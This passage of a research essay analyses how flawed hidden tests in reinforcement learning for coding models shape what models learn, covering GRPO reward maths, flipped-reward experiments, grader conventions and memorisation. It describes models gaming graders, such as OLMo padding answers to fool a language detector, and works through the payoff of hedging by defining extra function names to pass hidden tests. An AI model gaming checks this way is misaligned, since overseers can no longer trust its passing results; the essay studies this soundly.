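But the task came up six times in the two runs with detailed records, and the totals are less lopsided. Of 48 attempts, 8 earned the reward and 15 failed only the wording test. When the team removed the check on the message, 11 of those 15 passed. Counting the 8 and the 11 as correct gives *c* ≈ 0.40 and *m* ≈ 0.42, which makes the two pushes about equal. The model still got the task wrong for ordinary reasons more than half the time, so the reward taught it something about the fix as well as the wording.

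The task moto-5137 is closer to impossible. Its issue asks for pagination (returning a long list one page at a time) in `list_accounts_for_parent`, but one hidden test also requires it in `list_organizational_units_for_parent`, which the issue never mentions. The starting model failed all eight of its initial attempts.

During training the model made 40 more attempts in five groups. In 30 of those attempts, the patch failed only the test of the second function. The only attempt that changed the second function was also the only one that earned the reward. Four groups therefore gave no training signal, and the fifth reinforced the one patch that did more than the issue asked. Under the variant, that patch got +0.875 and the other seven in its group got −0.125, although most of the seven had probably done what the user requested.

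The same estimate as before gives *c* ≈ 0.78 and *m* ≈ 0.03, with a push toward the unrequested change about four times as large as the push toward a correct fix. These numbers are very rough because they come from only forty attempts, and a single success determines *m*. The total push was also small, because the model almost never received any signal from this task.

### Why a pass-rate filter misses the active errors

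Developers know that unsolved tasks waste computing power, and many remove them. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a coding model partly on SWE-Gym and initially discarded every task that the model failed in all 16 trial attempts. Once its success rate on the remaining tasks passed a threshold, they brought back the discarded tasks on which it had improved.

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) filters during training instead. It discards each group whose attempts all passed or all failed, because these groups contribute no gradient, and keeps sampling until the batch is filled with groups that do. Without the filter, a batch with many discardable groups bases its update on fewer tasks, which makes the update noisier. Adding the filter raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42% to 50%.

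Such filters work well if the grader is right. Yu and colleagues also rewrote their mathematics problems so that every answer was a whole number, which removes most disputes about format. On a coding task with an unstated convention, a filter's decision depends only on how many attempts failed, not why.

In the toy model, whether a flawed task gets through the filter depends on how easy the convention is to guess. Suppose a model writes a correct fix 90% of the time. If it matches the convention in 2% of attempts, all eight attempts in a group fail 86% of the time, and the filter will probably drop the task. If it matches in 50% of attempts, all eight fail less than 1% of the time, and the filter will almost certainly keep the task, even though the defect is the same. The filter therefore tends to keep the flawed tasks from which the model can learn the convention.

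A moderate pass rate does not identify the problem either. In the second case the model passes 45% of the time, as it would on a sound task that was moderately difficult for it. A developer would have to compare the tests with the task text to tell the two apart.

The SWE-Gym records show the same split. Dropping every never-solved task would remove 57 of the 142 flawed tasks (40%) but only 21 of the 482 gradient-carrying groups on flawed tasks (4%).

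Zhang and colleagues also trained models on a filtered set, in which they replaced the 77 never-solved tasks with others that the model sometimes solved. As intended, this cut the share of groups in which every attempt failed from 20.7% to 8.3%. But flawed tasks still supplied 19.9% of the groups that carried gradient, and because more groups carried gradient overall, the number from flawed tasks rose from 482 to about 540. Averaged over two benchmarks, models trained on the filtered set did no better than those trained on the original tasks.

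The filter also discards some sound tasks. In the audited training set, the never-solved tasks had tests that a correct fix could pass, and they supplied 6.9% of the gradient-carrying groups. A model can learn from such tasks once it begins to solve them, but a filter based on its first eight attempts removes them before it can.

Eight attempts are a poor basis for calling a task unsolvable. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), Chakma, Sakib and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems, using groups of eight attempts per problem. Of 218 problems on which the model earned no reward during at least one training run, it solved 116 at least once in 128 later attempts. They also estimated that two measurements, each with 8 to 16 attempts per problem, would agree on only 63% to 73% of the problems selected as hard.

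These were mathematics problems and a much smaller model, but code has the same sampling problem. Whether a flawed task is silent or active is therefore a matter of degree. At the moto task's rate of one success in 40, a group of eight carries gradient 18% of the time. A group of 64, the size Shao and colleagues used for GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, would carry gradient 80% of the time. A developer who samples more attempts, or starts from a model that guesses conventions better, will turn some silent flawed tasks into active ones.

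Removing tasks during training could have a similar effect. When Liu and colleagues trained on uncurated data, they retired tasks that their model always solved and tasks that it repeatedly failed. A task whose unstated convention the model guesses only some of the time meets neither condition, so it stays in the pool. Such tasks should make up a growing share of the pool as the model masters the sound tasks and they leave it, though Liu and colleagues did not measure this.

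DAPO's filter acts on each group separately, so it can keep a flawed task on one visit and discard it on another. On moto-5137, it would have discarded the four groups whose attempts all received the same reward, replaced them with groups from other tasks, and kept the one in which the unrequested change was rewarded.

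## Do wrong rejections act like random grading errors?

Wrong rejections act only partly like random grading errors. A grader that rejected correct attempts at random would mostly just slow learning, and several experiments support this. A grader that enforces an unstated convention also slows learning, but it rejects the same kind of correct attempt each time, so the model can learn to avoid the rejection.

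### The random-error formula

A grader's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct attempts it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong attempts it accepts. Youden's index, or *J*, is TPR minus FPR. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a grader that accepts correct and wrong attempts equally often, and negative for a grader that accepts wrong attempts more often than correct ones.

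Suppose an attempt is correct with probability *c*. If the errors are random, every correct attempt has the same chance of acceptance, and so does every wrong one. The expected reward is then:

```
expected reward = TPR × c + FPR × (1 − c)
                = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × c
                = FPR + J × c
```

Now take a grader that never accepts wrong work but rejects 30% of correct attempts at random. Its FPR is 0 and its *J* is 0.7. A method that succeeds 60% of the time earns 0.42 on average, and one that succeeds 30% of the time earns 0.21. A perfect grader would give them 0.60 and 0.30. Both averages shrink by the same factor, so the better method still earns twice as much. Random wrong rejections weaken the signal without changing which method ranks higher.

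GRPO's comparison with the group average cancels the constant FPR. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues show that the expected gap between the advantage of a correct attempt and that of a wrong one is *J* divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The following table applies this to the grader that rejects 30% of correct work:

| Share of attempts that are correct | Gap, perfect grader | Gap, 30% random rejections |
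|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.33 | 2.74 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| 0.90 | 3.33 | 1.45 |
| 0.99 | 10.05 | 1.52 |

Wrong rejections remove little of the training signal for a weak model but most of it for a strong one. A perfect grader gives zeros only to real mistakes, and when 99% of attempts are correct, GRPO reacts strongly to each zero. At the same success rate, about 97% of the faulty grader's zeros go to correct solutions.

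### Why noise might change only the speed

Rad and colleagues model training as a multi-armed bandit, the standard picture of a gambler who chooses repeatedly among slot machines. Each machine stands for a recurring way of solving a task, and some of these ways are wrong. If *p* is the share of attempts that are wrong, σ the standard deviation of the rewards and η the learning rate, then *p* changes over time according to:

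```
dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²
```

Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* alone determines the direction. If *J* is positive, wrong answers die out, however noisy the grader is. If *J* is zero, the model drifts without improving, and if *J* is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues summarise the case of a positive *J* as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise changes how fast the model improves but not where it ends up.

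The slowdown from wrong rejections can be severe, though. Late in training with a perfect grader, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is training time, so cutting it tenfold requires training about 3.2 times as long. If the grader rejects some correct work, the share falls in proportion to 1/*t*, and the same cut requires training ten times as long. In this model, wrong acceptances alone don't change the exponent.

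To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python tasks and corrupted the rewards to produce different values of *J*. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative, as the theory predicted. But after two passes through the data, the runs with corrupted rewards still hadn't caught up with the clean run. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, reports that at *J* = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 with a clean grader.

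More training may not close such a gap. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen models with random grading errors on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The accuracy gap persisted even when the models made more attempts per problem. Many training setups also penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. According to Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues' own theory predicts that the end point of training with this penalty depends on *J*, so in that case noise does affect the final result.

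El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025) trained with such a penalty in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. Gupta and Joshi put their losses from random flips at 0.2 to 30.7 points. Part of that range is probably due to the setup, because restoring a common safeguard that limits the size of each update raised the score under noise by about 6 points.

### Experiments with flipped rewards

The most detailed test on code comes from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and gave it 16 attempts per problem. With a chosen probability, they swapped passes and failures on every test for all 16 attempts. They made this random choice again each time the model returned to a problem. They then evaluated the trained model on 90 other problems with correct tests.

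If the probability of a flip is *f*, both error rates equal *f* and *J* is 1 − 2*f*. The scores below are each run's best, averaged over three to six runs. A score is roughly the share of unit tests passed, and the untrained model scored 0.487.

| Groups flipped | *J* | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 |
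| 50% | 0 | 0.599 |

Noise of up to 20% lowered scores by less than a point, though Plesner and colleagues' confidence interval for scores late in training at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The model still improved at 50% noise, where the tests carry no information, probably because the researchers kept a penalty for answers without a proper code block.

Much of this tolerance follows from the algebra. Inverting every reward in a group exactly reverses the sign of each advantage. If a random fraction *f* of groups is inverted, the model on average receives the correct advantages multiplied by 1 − 2*f*, which keep the correct sign as long as *f* is below one half.

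Flipping grades on individual attempts did more harm than flipping them for whole groups, the kind of noise behind the headline results. With 10% of attempts flipped separately, Qwen3 8B reached 0.864, against 0.891 with 10% of whole groups flipped over the same training length. GLM4 9B reached 0.866 against 0.900. Each individual-flip result rests on only one or two runs, but the difference has a plausible explanation. A group of all-correct attempts contributes nothing to the update under a perfect grader, or if the grader flips the whole group. If the grader wrongly rejects just one of eight correct attempts, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 and the update pushes against it.

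Plesner and colleagues also tried separate rates for the two errors. When they set the wrong-rejection rate to 50% and the wrong-acceptance rate to 5%, the best score was 0.896, almost the same as with a clean grader. In this design, a wrong rejection zeroed every reward in the group. About half of the groups therefore gave no training signal, much like groups on never-solved tasks, except that each problem could be graded correctly on the next visit. This single run mostly shows that the model could do without half of its groups on a small set of easy problems, rather than that wrong rejections are harmless.

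Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found a similar tolerance in mathematics. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems with four attempts each, and flipped the rewards of all four attempts on randomly chosen problems. With rewards flipped on 40% of problems, the model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. At 50%, training collapsed. They avoided flipping single attempts because they expected this only to slow convergence, but that expectation fits poorly with what Plesner and colleagues later measured on code.

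The 72% is less reassuring in light of another of their experiments, in which they stopped checking answers and rewarded the model for phrases such as "first, I need to". It still peaked at 70.21%. Most of the gain on this benchmark evidently didn't require a grader that could tell correct answers from wrong ones, so the benchmark is a poor measure of how much damage a bad grader does. Lv and colleagues also limit their conclusion to models that already reason well. Llama-3.1-8B, which reasons less well, tolerated noise poorly, and Gupta and Joshi note that it collapsed at 30% flips even though a *J* of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. This difference between models matters for the whole literature, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

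Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, found larger losses and tried to undo them. They model the grader's errors as random, with separate rates for wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. One of their examples of a wrong rejection is a rule-based checker marking 12/36 wrong because the reference answer is 1/3.

If both error rates are known, the random-error formula can be inverted by subtracting the FPR from the observed reward and dividing by *J*, which gives a number whose average equals the chance of being correct. Cai and colleagues call their version of this a backward correction. Their forward correction reweights the updates instead and needs only the rate of wrong rejections, which they estimate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi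 point out that subtracting one constant from every reward in a group and dividing by another leaves GRPO's normalised advantages unchanged, so a backward correction has to come after the normalisation.

Gupta and Joshi report that when the errors depended on the format of the answer, uncorrected training reached a score of 20.4 and the forward correction raised it to 31.2. Uncorrected noise also damaged abilities outside the task, lowering Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of school science questions from 73.9 to 43.9. With the errors that real graders make, the correction produced a smaller gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points.

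### Training on wrong reference answers

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Lv and colleagues. Zhu and Kang argue that random flips are a poor model of practical training because the grader usually follows fixed rules and repeats its mistakes. They corrupted the reference answers instead of the rewards.

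Zhu and Kang started with a public dataset in which an earlier team had labelled mathematics problems with wrong answers produced by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They rechecked it with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a language-model judge and manual samples, and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. They removed these problems and used GRPO to train the same model on the remaining 12,769, whose answers were truly wrong.

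The resulting model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. The accuracy loss, averaged over several benchmarks, grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from about 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. When half the answers were wrong, Cai and colleagues' forward correction didn't restore the lost accuracy, even when given the true error rates.

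Zhu and Kang then tested natural errors on a task where a model turns questions into database queries. They checked 600 training examples from the BIRD dataset and corrected 372 of them (62%). Five models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

The formula for *J* explains much of the disagreement. When the reference answer is wrong, the grader rejects every correct attempt, so the TPR on that problem is 0. It also rewards any attempt that makes the same mistake as the reference, so the FPR is above 0 and *J* is negative. The mistakes in Zhu and Kang's mathematics data came from the model they were training, so it repeated them easily. Its average reward was 149% higher than on clean data, while its answers became less varied. They call this a confirmation bias loop. Random flips at rates below one half never make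 *J* negative, and correct rewards on other visits to a problem tend to cancel out a reversed one.

The two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest. A loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels is not far from what Plesner and colleagues found at moderate noise, though the models and tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

Like a wrong reference answer, a test with an unstated convention keeps making the same error, but it doesn't reward wrong work. If it accepts only correct patches, its FPR is 0 and its *J* can't fall below 0. Misleading task descriptions are worse because they can make *J* negative. In the table-of-contents task from SWE-Bench Pro, only a patch that departs from the prescribed spacing can pass, so the grader's *J* is negative when judged by the task text.

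### Where the reassurance stops

The random-error formula assumes that every correct attempt is equally likely to be rejected. A test that checks for an unstated convention violates this assumption because it accepts every correct attempt that follows the convention and rejects all other correct attempts.

The toy model of two pushes, with its expected reward of *cm*, makes the consequence exact. That reward is the random-error formula with an FPR of 0 and *J* = *m*, the chance of matching the convention. A developer who measured only error rates couldn't distinguish this grader from one that rejects a share 1 − *m* of correct work by chance. Training can distinguish them, because the expected reward can change in two ways:

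```
change in expected reward = J × (change in c) + c × (change in J)
```

If grading errors are random, the model can't influence which correct attempts the grader rejects, so *J* is fixed and the second term is zero. But if the grader requires an unstated convention, *J* depends on the model's behaviour, and the model can raise its reward by matching the convention more often. The push toward correctness is the same in both cases, and the convention adds a second push toward matching it.

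The pandas task, whose test requires the project's own warning text, shows the same difference in actual rewards. If the grader had rejected the same number of patches at random, some of the rejected patches would have contained the project's sentence, and some patches with other wordings would have passed. Over many groups, the updates toward and away from each wording would have largely cancelled out. In the real task, the test rejected every wording but the project's each time, so the updates added up.

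Rad and colleagues' bandit model leads to a similar conclusion. They find that under random errors, training converges on whichever correct method the model used most at the start. If a hidden test accepts only one of those methods, that method has the highest expected reward, so the same selection process should make training converge on it even if it starts out rare, as long as it appears in some attempts.

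Plesner and colleagues write that their "controlled experiments do not model persistent verifier blind spots." They redrew the errors each time training returned to a problem, so no problem had a permanent grading fault, and they list robustness to persistent biases among the things they did not establish. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* is therefore good evidence about graders that err by chance, but little evidence about a test that always requires `get_annotation`.

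Corrections based on error rates have the same problem. They treat all rejected attempts alike, so they can't single out the correct patch with a different warning text. If no attempt ever matches a task's convention, *J* is zero, and the backward correction would divide by zero. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of mathematics graders, makes the general point that these corrections use only error rates, while the effect of systematic errors also depends on their pattern.

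*J* also varies between tasks in a training set. The rough estimates from the SWE-Gym logs were about 0.4 for the pandas task and 0.03 for moto-5137, while a sound test has a *J* near 1. The share of SWE-Gym tasks with false negatives, 55%, therefore can't be used in the formula as a wrong-rejection rate.

Still, systematic errors don't always do more damage than random ones. In controlled arithmetic tasks, *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* found that consistent wrong rejections had effects similar to random noise, and that consistent wrong acceptances were more dangerous.

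A consistent bias in grading outweighs random errors only if the model encounters it often enough, and coding runs may not repeat a task often. In Zhang and colleagues' SWE-Gym experiments, each run had 1,280 groups for 512 tasks, so the model saw a typical task two or three times. That gives it little chance to learn the wording of one pandas warning. It would be rewarded far more often for following a convention that many tasks share, such as a project's usual way of naming functions or phrasing errors.

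## Does the model adopt the grader's convention?

A model adopts the grader's convention if the same convention decides the reward on many tasks. In experiments with arithmetic problems, small language models changed their formatting, and even their language, to suit a faulty grader. There is much less evidence that coding models pick up house style (the naming, wording and layout habits of the projects behind a benchmark). None of the studies described below separates habits a model learned through reward from habits it already had.

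### Arithmetic with a faulty grader

The clearest experiments are in *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* (2026), by Egashira, Vero and colleagues. The models had to calculate sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these exactly, so the researchers could train with a faulty grader and still track how often the answers were really correct.

The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, two small models from different developers. Training ran for 500 steps, each with 64 problems and four attempts per problem. Before training, about a fifth of the attempts were correct, and training with an accurate grader raised that to roughly nine in ten. No problem came up twice, so the models couldn't benefit from memorising answers.

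The first kind of faulty grader enforced a format. In LaTeX, a typesetting language, the characters `\[` open a formula on its own line, and the models used them often. One grader gave no reward to correct answers that contained `\[`, and another gave none to correct answers that lacked it. The prompt only told the model to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, so both rules were unstated conventions.

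After training, the researchers tested each model on 500 new problems with an accurate grader. The table shows the percentage of attempts that were correct:

| Grader during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Accurate | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
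| Rejects correct answers with `\[` | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without `\[` | 85.1 | 84.6 |

In three of the four runs with a format rule, the model finished within a point of the one trained on accurate rewards. Egashira and colleagues call this delayed training. The model first stops producing the format the grader rejects. From then on, the grader scores its answers correctly and it learns arithmetic normally.

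The toy model of two pushes predicts the same thing, since the grader rarely makes mistakes once the model nearly always follows the convention. The mistakes of a grader that rejects at random don't become rarer as the model learns, which probably explains why OLMo did better with the rule against `\[` than with either rate of random rejection. A shared convention can therefore change how a model writes while barely reducing its accuracy.

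The fourth run is a partial exception, because OLMo ended about nine points lower when the grader required `\[`. The researchers class this as a delay too, but the gap remained after 500 steps, and it is unclear whether more training would have closed it.

The second kind of faulty grader was deliberately extreme. It ran the language detector langdetect on each answer and gave no reward to anything labelled as English. The models almost always answered in English, so at first the grader rejected nearly every correct answer. Both models still improved, but after a longer delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo filled its answers with repetitive English words, which caused the detector to mislabel them as another language.

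A rough calculation suggests how training could begin when almost no attempts earn the reward. Suppose a fifth of attempts are correct and one in fifty of those gets past the detector. About one of the 256 attempts in a step would then earn the reward. This signal is weak, but every such reward, on any problem, pushes the model toward the same change, so the next step should contain slightly more rewarded attempts.

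OLMo's solution also shows that the reward reinforces whatever passes the grader. The researchers intended a rule against English, but OLMo found a weakness in the detector. Similarly, a coding model trained on a strict test would learn whatever passes the test, which may differ from the project's convention.

Wrong acceptances did far more damage than wrong rejections. When the grader accepted any answer within 10% of the right one, Qwen finished at 69.2 and OLMo at 54.3. Within about 50 steps nearly every attempt earned the reward, so the groups stopped producing a gradient. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", both models learned to write something that looked like code and put an arbitrary number in the box, and they finished at 0.6 and 2.0. Wrong acceptances let a model earn the reward without getting the sum right, but a model that avoids a wrong rejection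 still has to get it right.

The broad pattern, in which wrong rejections cause delay and wrong acceptances cause lasting damage, also appeared with two other training algorithms and with a larger model, OLMo3-32B. But Egashira and colleagues point out that they wrote the faulty rules themselves and tested them on one simple kind of task. Real graders may have several faults that interact, and the faults may depend on the task as well as the answer. They list code generation among the areas that still need testing. They note that if a grader rejects everything in one domain, training in that domain can't progress, which matches what happened on the never-solved tasks in SWE-Gym.

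### What makes a convention learnable

The format rule applied to every problem, so a reward on one sum helped the model on the next. Hidden tests in coding tasks often require a detail, such as a name, that matters in only one task. A model can guess or remember the name, but there is no rule to learn. For example, a reward for naming a function `get_annotation` in Pylint doesn't help a model guess that a Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only`.

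The number of repetitions also differs enormously. The arithmetic runs had 32,000 groups that all shared one rule, while each SWE-Gym run by Zhang and colleagues visited a typical task only two or three times. If the 512 coding tasks came in equal shares from 12 projects, as many as in SWE-bench, the model would meet each kind of convention about this often:

| The convention applies to | Tasks | Groups per run |
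|---|---|---|
| One coding task | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| All tasks from one of 12 projects | about 43 | about 107 |
| All 512 coding tasks | 512 | 1,280 |
| All arithmetic problems | 32,000 | 32,000 |

The figure for one project is an upper limit, since only some of its tests would check the convention and only some of those groups would produce a gradient. Still, a hundred groups give the model much more practice than two or three. If a model learns house style through reward, it should do so on a collection drawn from a few projects whose contributors phrase errors and name functions in similar ways.

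It is harder to predict what the model would learn from those hundred groups. Where neighbouring files show a project's naming habits, the model could earn the reward by reading those files and copying the habits, which would serve it well in any project. It could also earn the reward by always writing code the way Django's contributors do. Both strategies produce the same patches and rewards on Django tasks, so their results would differ only on other projects.

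Tests can also check the name of an imported function, the text of a message, a return value or the location of a file, but most don't check comments, spacing or function length. The update applies to the whole attempt, so it might reinforce some habits in those areas when they appear alongside a rewarded name, but the reward doesn't select for them. Any house style that hidden tests teach would therefore consist mostly of names and strings.

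Even when each convention applies to only one task, training could teach the model a general habit of recalling how the original project did it. In the pandas task, for example, the reward went to attempts that reproduced the project's own warning text. A model that tries harder to remember the published code would do better on every task of this type, even though the details differ. This is a plausible guess, and the experiments described here don't test it.

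### Do trained agents cling to familiar names?

The nearest direct evidence comes from agents that use tools, such as a weather service or an online shop. The prompt lists each tool's name and description, and researchers can rename the tools after training to see whether the agent learned to read the descriptions or to pick familiar names. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) explain in *One Task, Many Interfaces* that an ordinary reward can't distinguish the two, because both kinds of agent make the same calls and earn the same reward as long as the names stay fixed.

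In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026), Gu, Li and colleagues tested this in 16 simulated environments, using agents trained on trajectories, which are records of a stronger model doing similar tasks. They renamed the actions, first with synonyms and then with meaningless symbols, and left the tasks and descriptions unchanged.

One of these agents, AgentLM-70B, scored 50.2 in a simulated shop with the original action names, 2.3 with synonyms, and 0 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which had not had this training, scored 46 with the original names and slightly more with the new ones. In another version of the shop, an agent kept trying to `click` after the researchers renamed the action `press`, although the environment listed only `find` and `press` as valid.

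Gu and colleagues measured the preference directly by offering each action under both its old and new names and comparing how often the agent chose each. On this scale, called interface reliance, 1 means no preference and higher scores mean a preference for the old name. Most untrained models scored close to 1. After training, scores reached 15.5 in a simulated household.

But the effect was uneven. AgentLM-70B strongly preferred the old names in the household (9.9), but its score there fell only from 50 to 45 and 35 after the renaming. In the shop it showed no preference (0.93), yet its score collapsed. So the preference score is a poor predictor of how much an agent's performance will drop when the old names disappear. The training data also seem to matter. Training on a different collection of trajectories raised Qwen3-8B's score from 10.8 to 86.4 in its version of the shop, and it still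 scored at least 80 after the renaming.

The habit can also weaken with further training. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through the data. Early on, the model improved on a database environment while its scores on the renamed version fell. Later, the renamed scores recovered and the model's preference for the old names shrank a little. The recovery was weaker in an operating-system environment.

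These agents learned by imitation, though, not reinforcement learning. Imitation rewards a model for reproducing each word of an example, including the names of the tools, while a pass/fail reward depends only on the outcome. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World*. They trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on made-up tool-use tasks about places and calculations, once by imitation and once with GRPO. When both versions did well with the original tools, they changed the tools.

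Both versions lost accuracy, but the one trained with GRPO lost less and made fewer invalid calls. In one test, a tool kept its familiar name but its new description forbade using it. The untrained model lost 29.8 points, and the versions trained by imitation lost 50 to 68, depending on how long they had trained. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning penalizes failed calls, which pushes an agent to read the descriptions. Even so, the GRPO version also became less robust as training continued.

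This is fairly good evidence that reward attaches a model to particular names less strongly than imitation does, at least when the prompt contains the right name. When hidden tests check unstated conventions, the prompt doesn't contain it, so the pressure that protected the GRPO agents is missing.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tools can still do much worse when those tools change. Tajdini and colleagues report that kinds of interface change absent from training cut a trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25%. We can't tell from this figure how much of the weakness came from training, because untrained models also do worse when tools change.

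Developers have tried to prevent the habit by varying the names during training. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes randomising the names of tools and their parameters so that the model depends less on memorised ones. This suggests that the designers expected the problem, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of it.

Such variation may not help much with unfamiliar interfaces. Tajdini and colleagues argue that it only widens the set of interfaces an agent depends on, because the agent is still rewarded separately on each one. Penalizing the agent for choosing different tools when two interfaces offer equivalent ones recovered 10.5% of accuracy under the unfamiliar changes. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a result that fits their argument. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of seven interface variants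 raised scores by 3.0 points on those variants but only 0.3 points on others, averaged over four benchmarks.

These results make it plausible that coding models would develop a naming habit, but they don't establish it, because calling a listed tool is much simpler than naming a new function in someone else's project.

### What project maintainers accept

If training had taught models the house style of popular Python projects, the projects' maintainers might like the models' patches. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) partly tests this. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches written by five AI models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers did not know which patches came from a model.

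The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the hidden tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. The adjustment is large because they approved only 68% of the 47 original human patches they reviewed, all of which their projects had already accepted.

Some rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but had poor code quality, which includes verbose code, bad style and failure to follow the project's standards. Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its additional passing patches had quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved on code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models.

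So these models had not absorbed the projects' standards well enough to satisfy their maintainers. We would expect this if the reward shapes only the names and strings that tests check, since the maintainers often complained about other things. But it is weak evidence against the idea that models learn house style. METR studied finished models without knowing which tasks their developers had used for training, and it did not compare any model before and after reinforcement learning. A patch can also contain the project's exact function name and still be too long. And since maintainers rejected a third of the code their own projects had accepted, house style is probably a looser standard than the term suggests.

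The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This doesn't necessarily contradict the much higher rates of wrong rejection in the audits. Maintainers judge a patch by the project's preferences, many of which its tests also reflect, while Zhang and colleagues judge it by what the task text asked for.

### Memory as a rival explanation

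When a coding model produces a name that the task never mentions, it may have memorized the answer during pretraining. In that stage, language models learn to predict huge amounts of text, including public code such as the projects behind SWE-bench.

OpenAI tested how much of this material models could reproduce. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach to their answers. All three reproduced the reference fix, or exact details of the task text, for at least some tasks. Gemini did so when given only the task's identifier, and its answer included the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the Astropy code word for word.

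The questioner knew the reference fixes, so it could have revealed parts of them. A second model checked the strongest cases for such leaks, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. The test shows that models remember some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report what share.

A model that remembers a task's solution can look as if it has learned the project's house style. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve, including the one that requires `edit_only`. It had apparently remembered the parameter, but someone who saw only the patches could easily conclude that training on hidden tests had taught it to write like a Django contributor.

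Pretraining and reward may also both contribute to the model's habit, since a reward can strengthen only what a model already produces at least occasionally. In the pandas task, for instance, pretraining probably supplied the project's own sentence and the reward then made it more likely. The useful question in such cases is how much the reward added.

Researchers could test whether the model adopts the grader's convention by training one copy of a pretrained model on the original tasks and another on tasks whose tests accept any correct fix. They would then count how often each copy, and the pretrained model itself, used a project's names and phrases unprompted, with separate counts for the projects in the training set, other established projects, and new code that belongs to no project. If only the copy trained on the original tasks used Django's phrasing in new code, reward would be the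 likely cause. If all three models used it equally often, pretraining would explain it.

Zhang and colleagues came close to this design by training the same base model on original and audited tasks with the same three random seeds. But they compared how many held-out tasks the resulting models solved, not how the models named things or worded their messages. The interface studies do measure attachment to names, and one compares reward with imitation, but their tasks involve calling tools rather than writing code for an existing project.

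## Does the model learn to hedge between possible conventions?

Models learn to hedge when the grader rewards any match. In question answering, trained models have listed several answers or given an answer vague enough to include the correct one. The same incentive exists in coding, but no published study appears to show that unstated conventions lead models to add second function names or duplicate files.

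Hedging should in one respect be easier to learn than house style, because a habit of defining two names could help on any task, in any project, where the test imports a name the model has to guess.

### Why a second name pays

Suppose a model has written a correct function, and the hidden test imports it under a name that the task never gives. Three names are plausible, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 covers everything else. In Python, a second name takes one extra line:

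```python
def get_annotation(node):
    ...

find_type_hint = get_annotation
```

The test can now import either name. The expected reward is the total probability of the names supplied, which is 0.5 for one name, 0.8 for two and 0.9 for three.

If each extra name reduces the reward by a fixed penalty, a name is worth adding only when its chance of being the right one exceeds that penalty. The second name is therefore worth adding while the penalty is below 0.3, and the third while it is below 0.1. At a penalty of 0.15, two names give the highest expected reward, 0.65, compared with 0.5 for one name and 0.6 for three.

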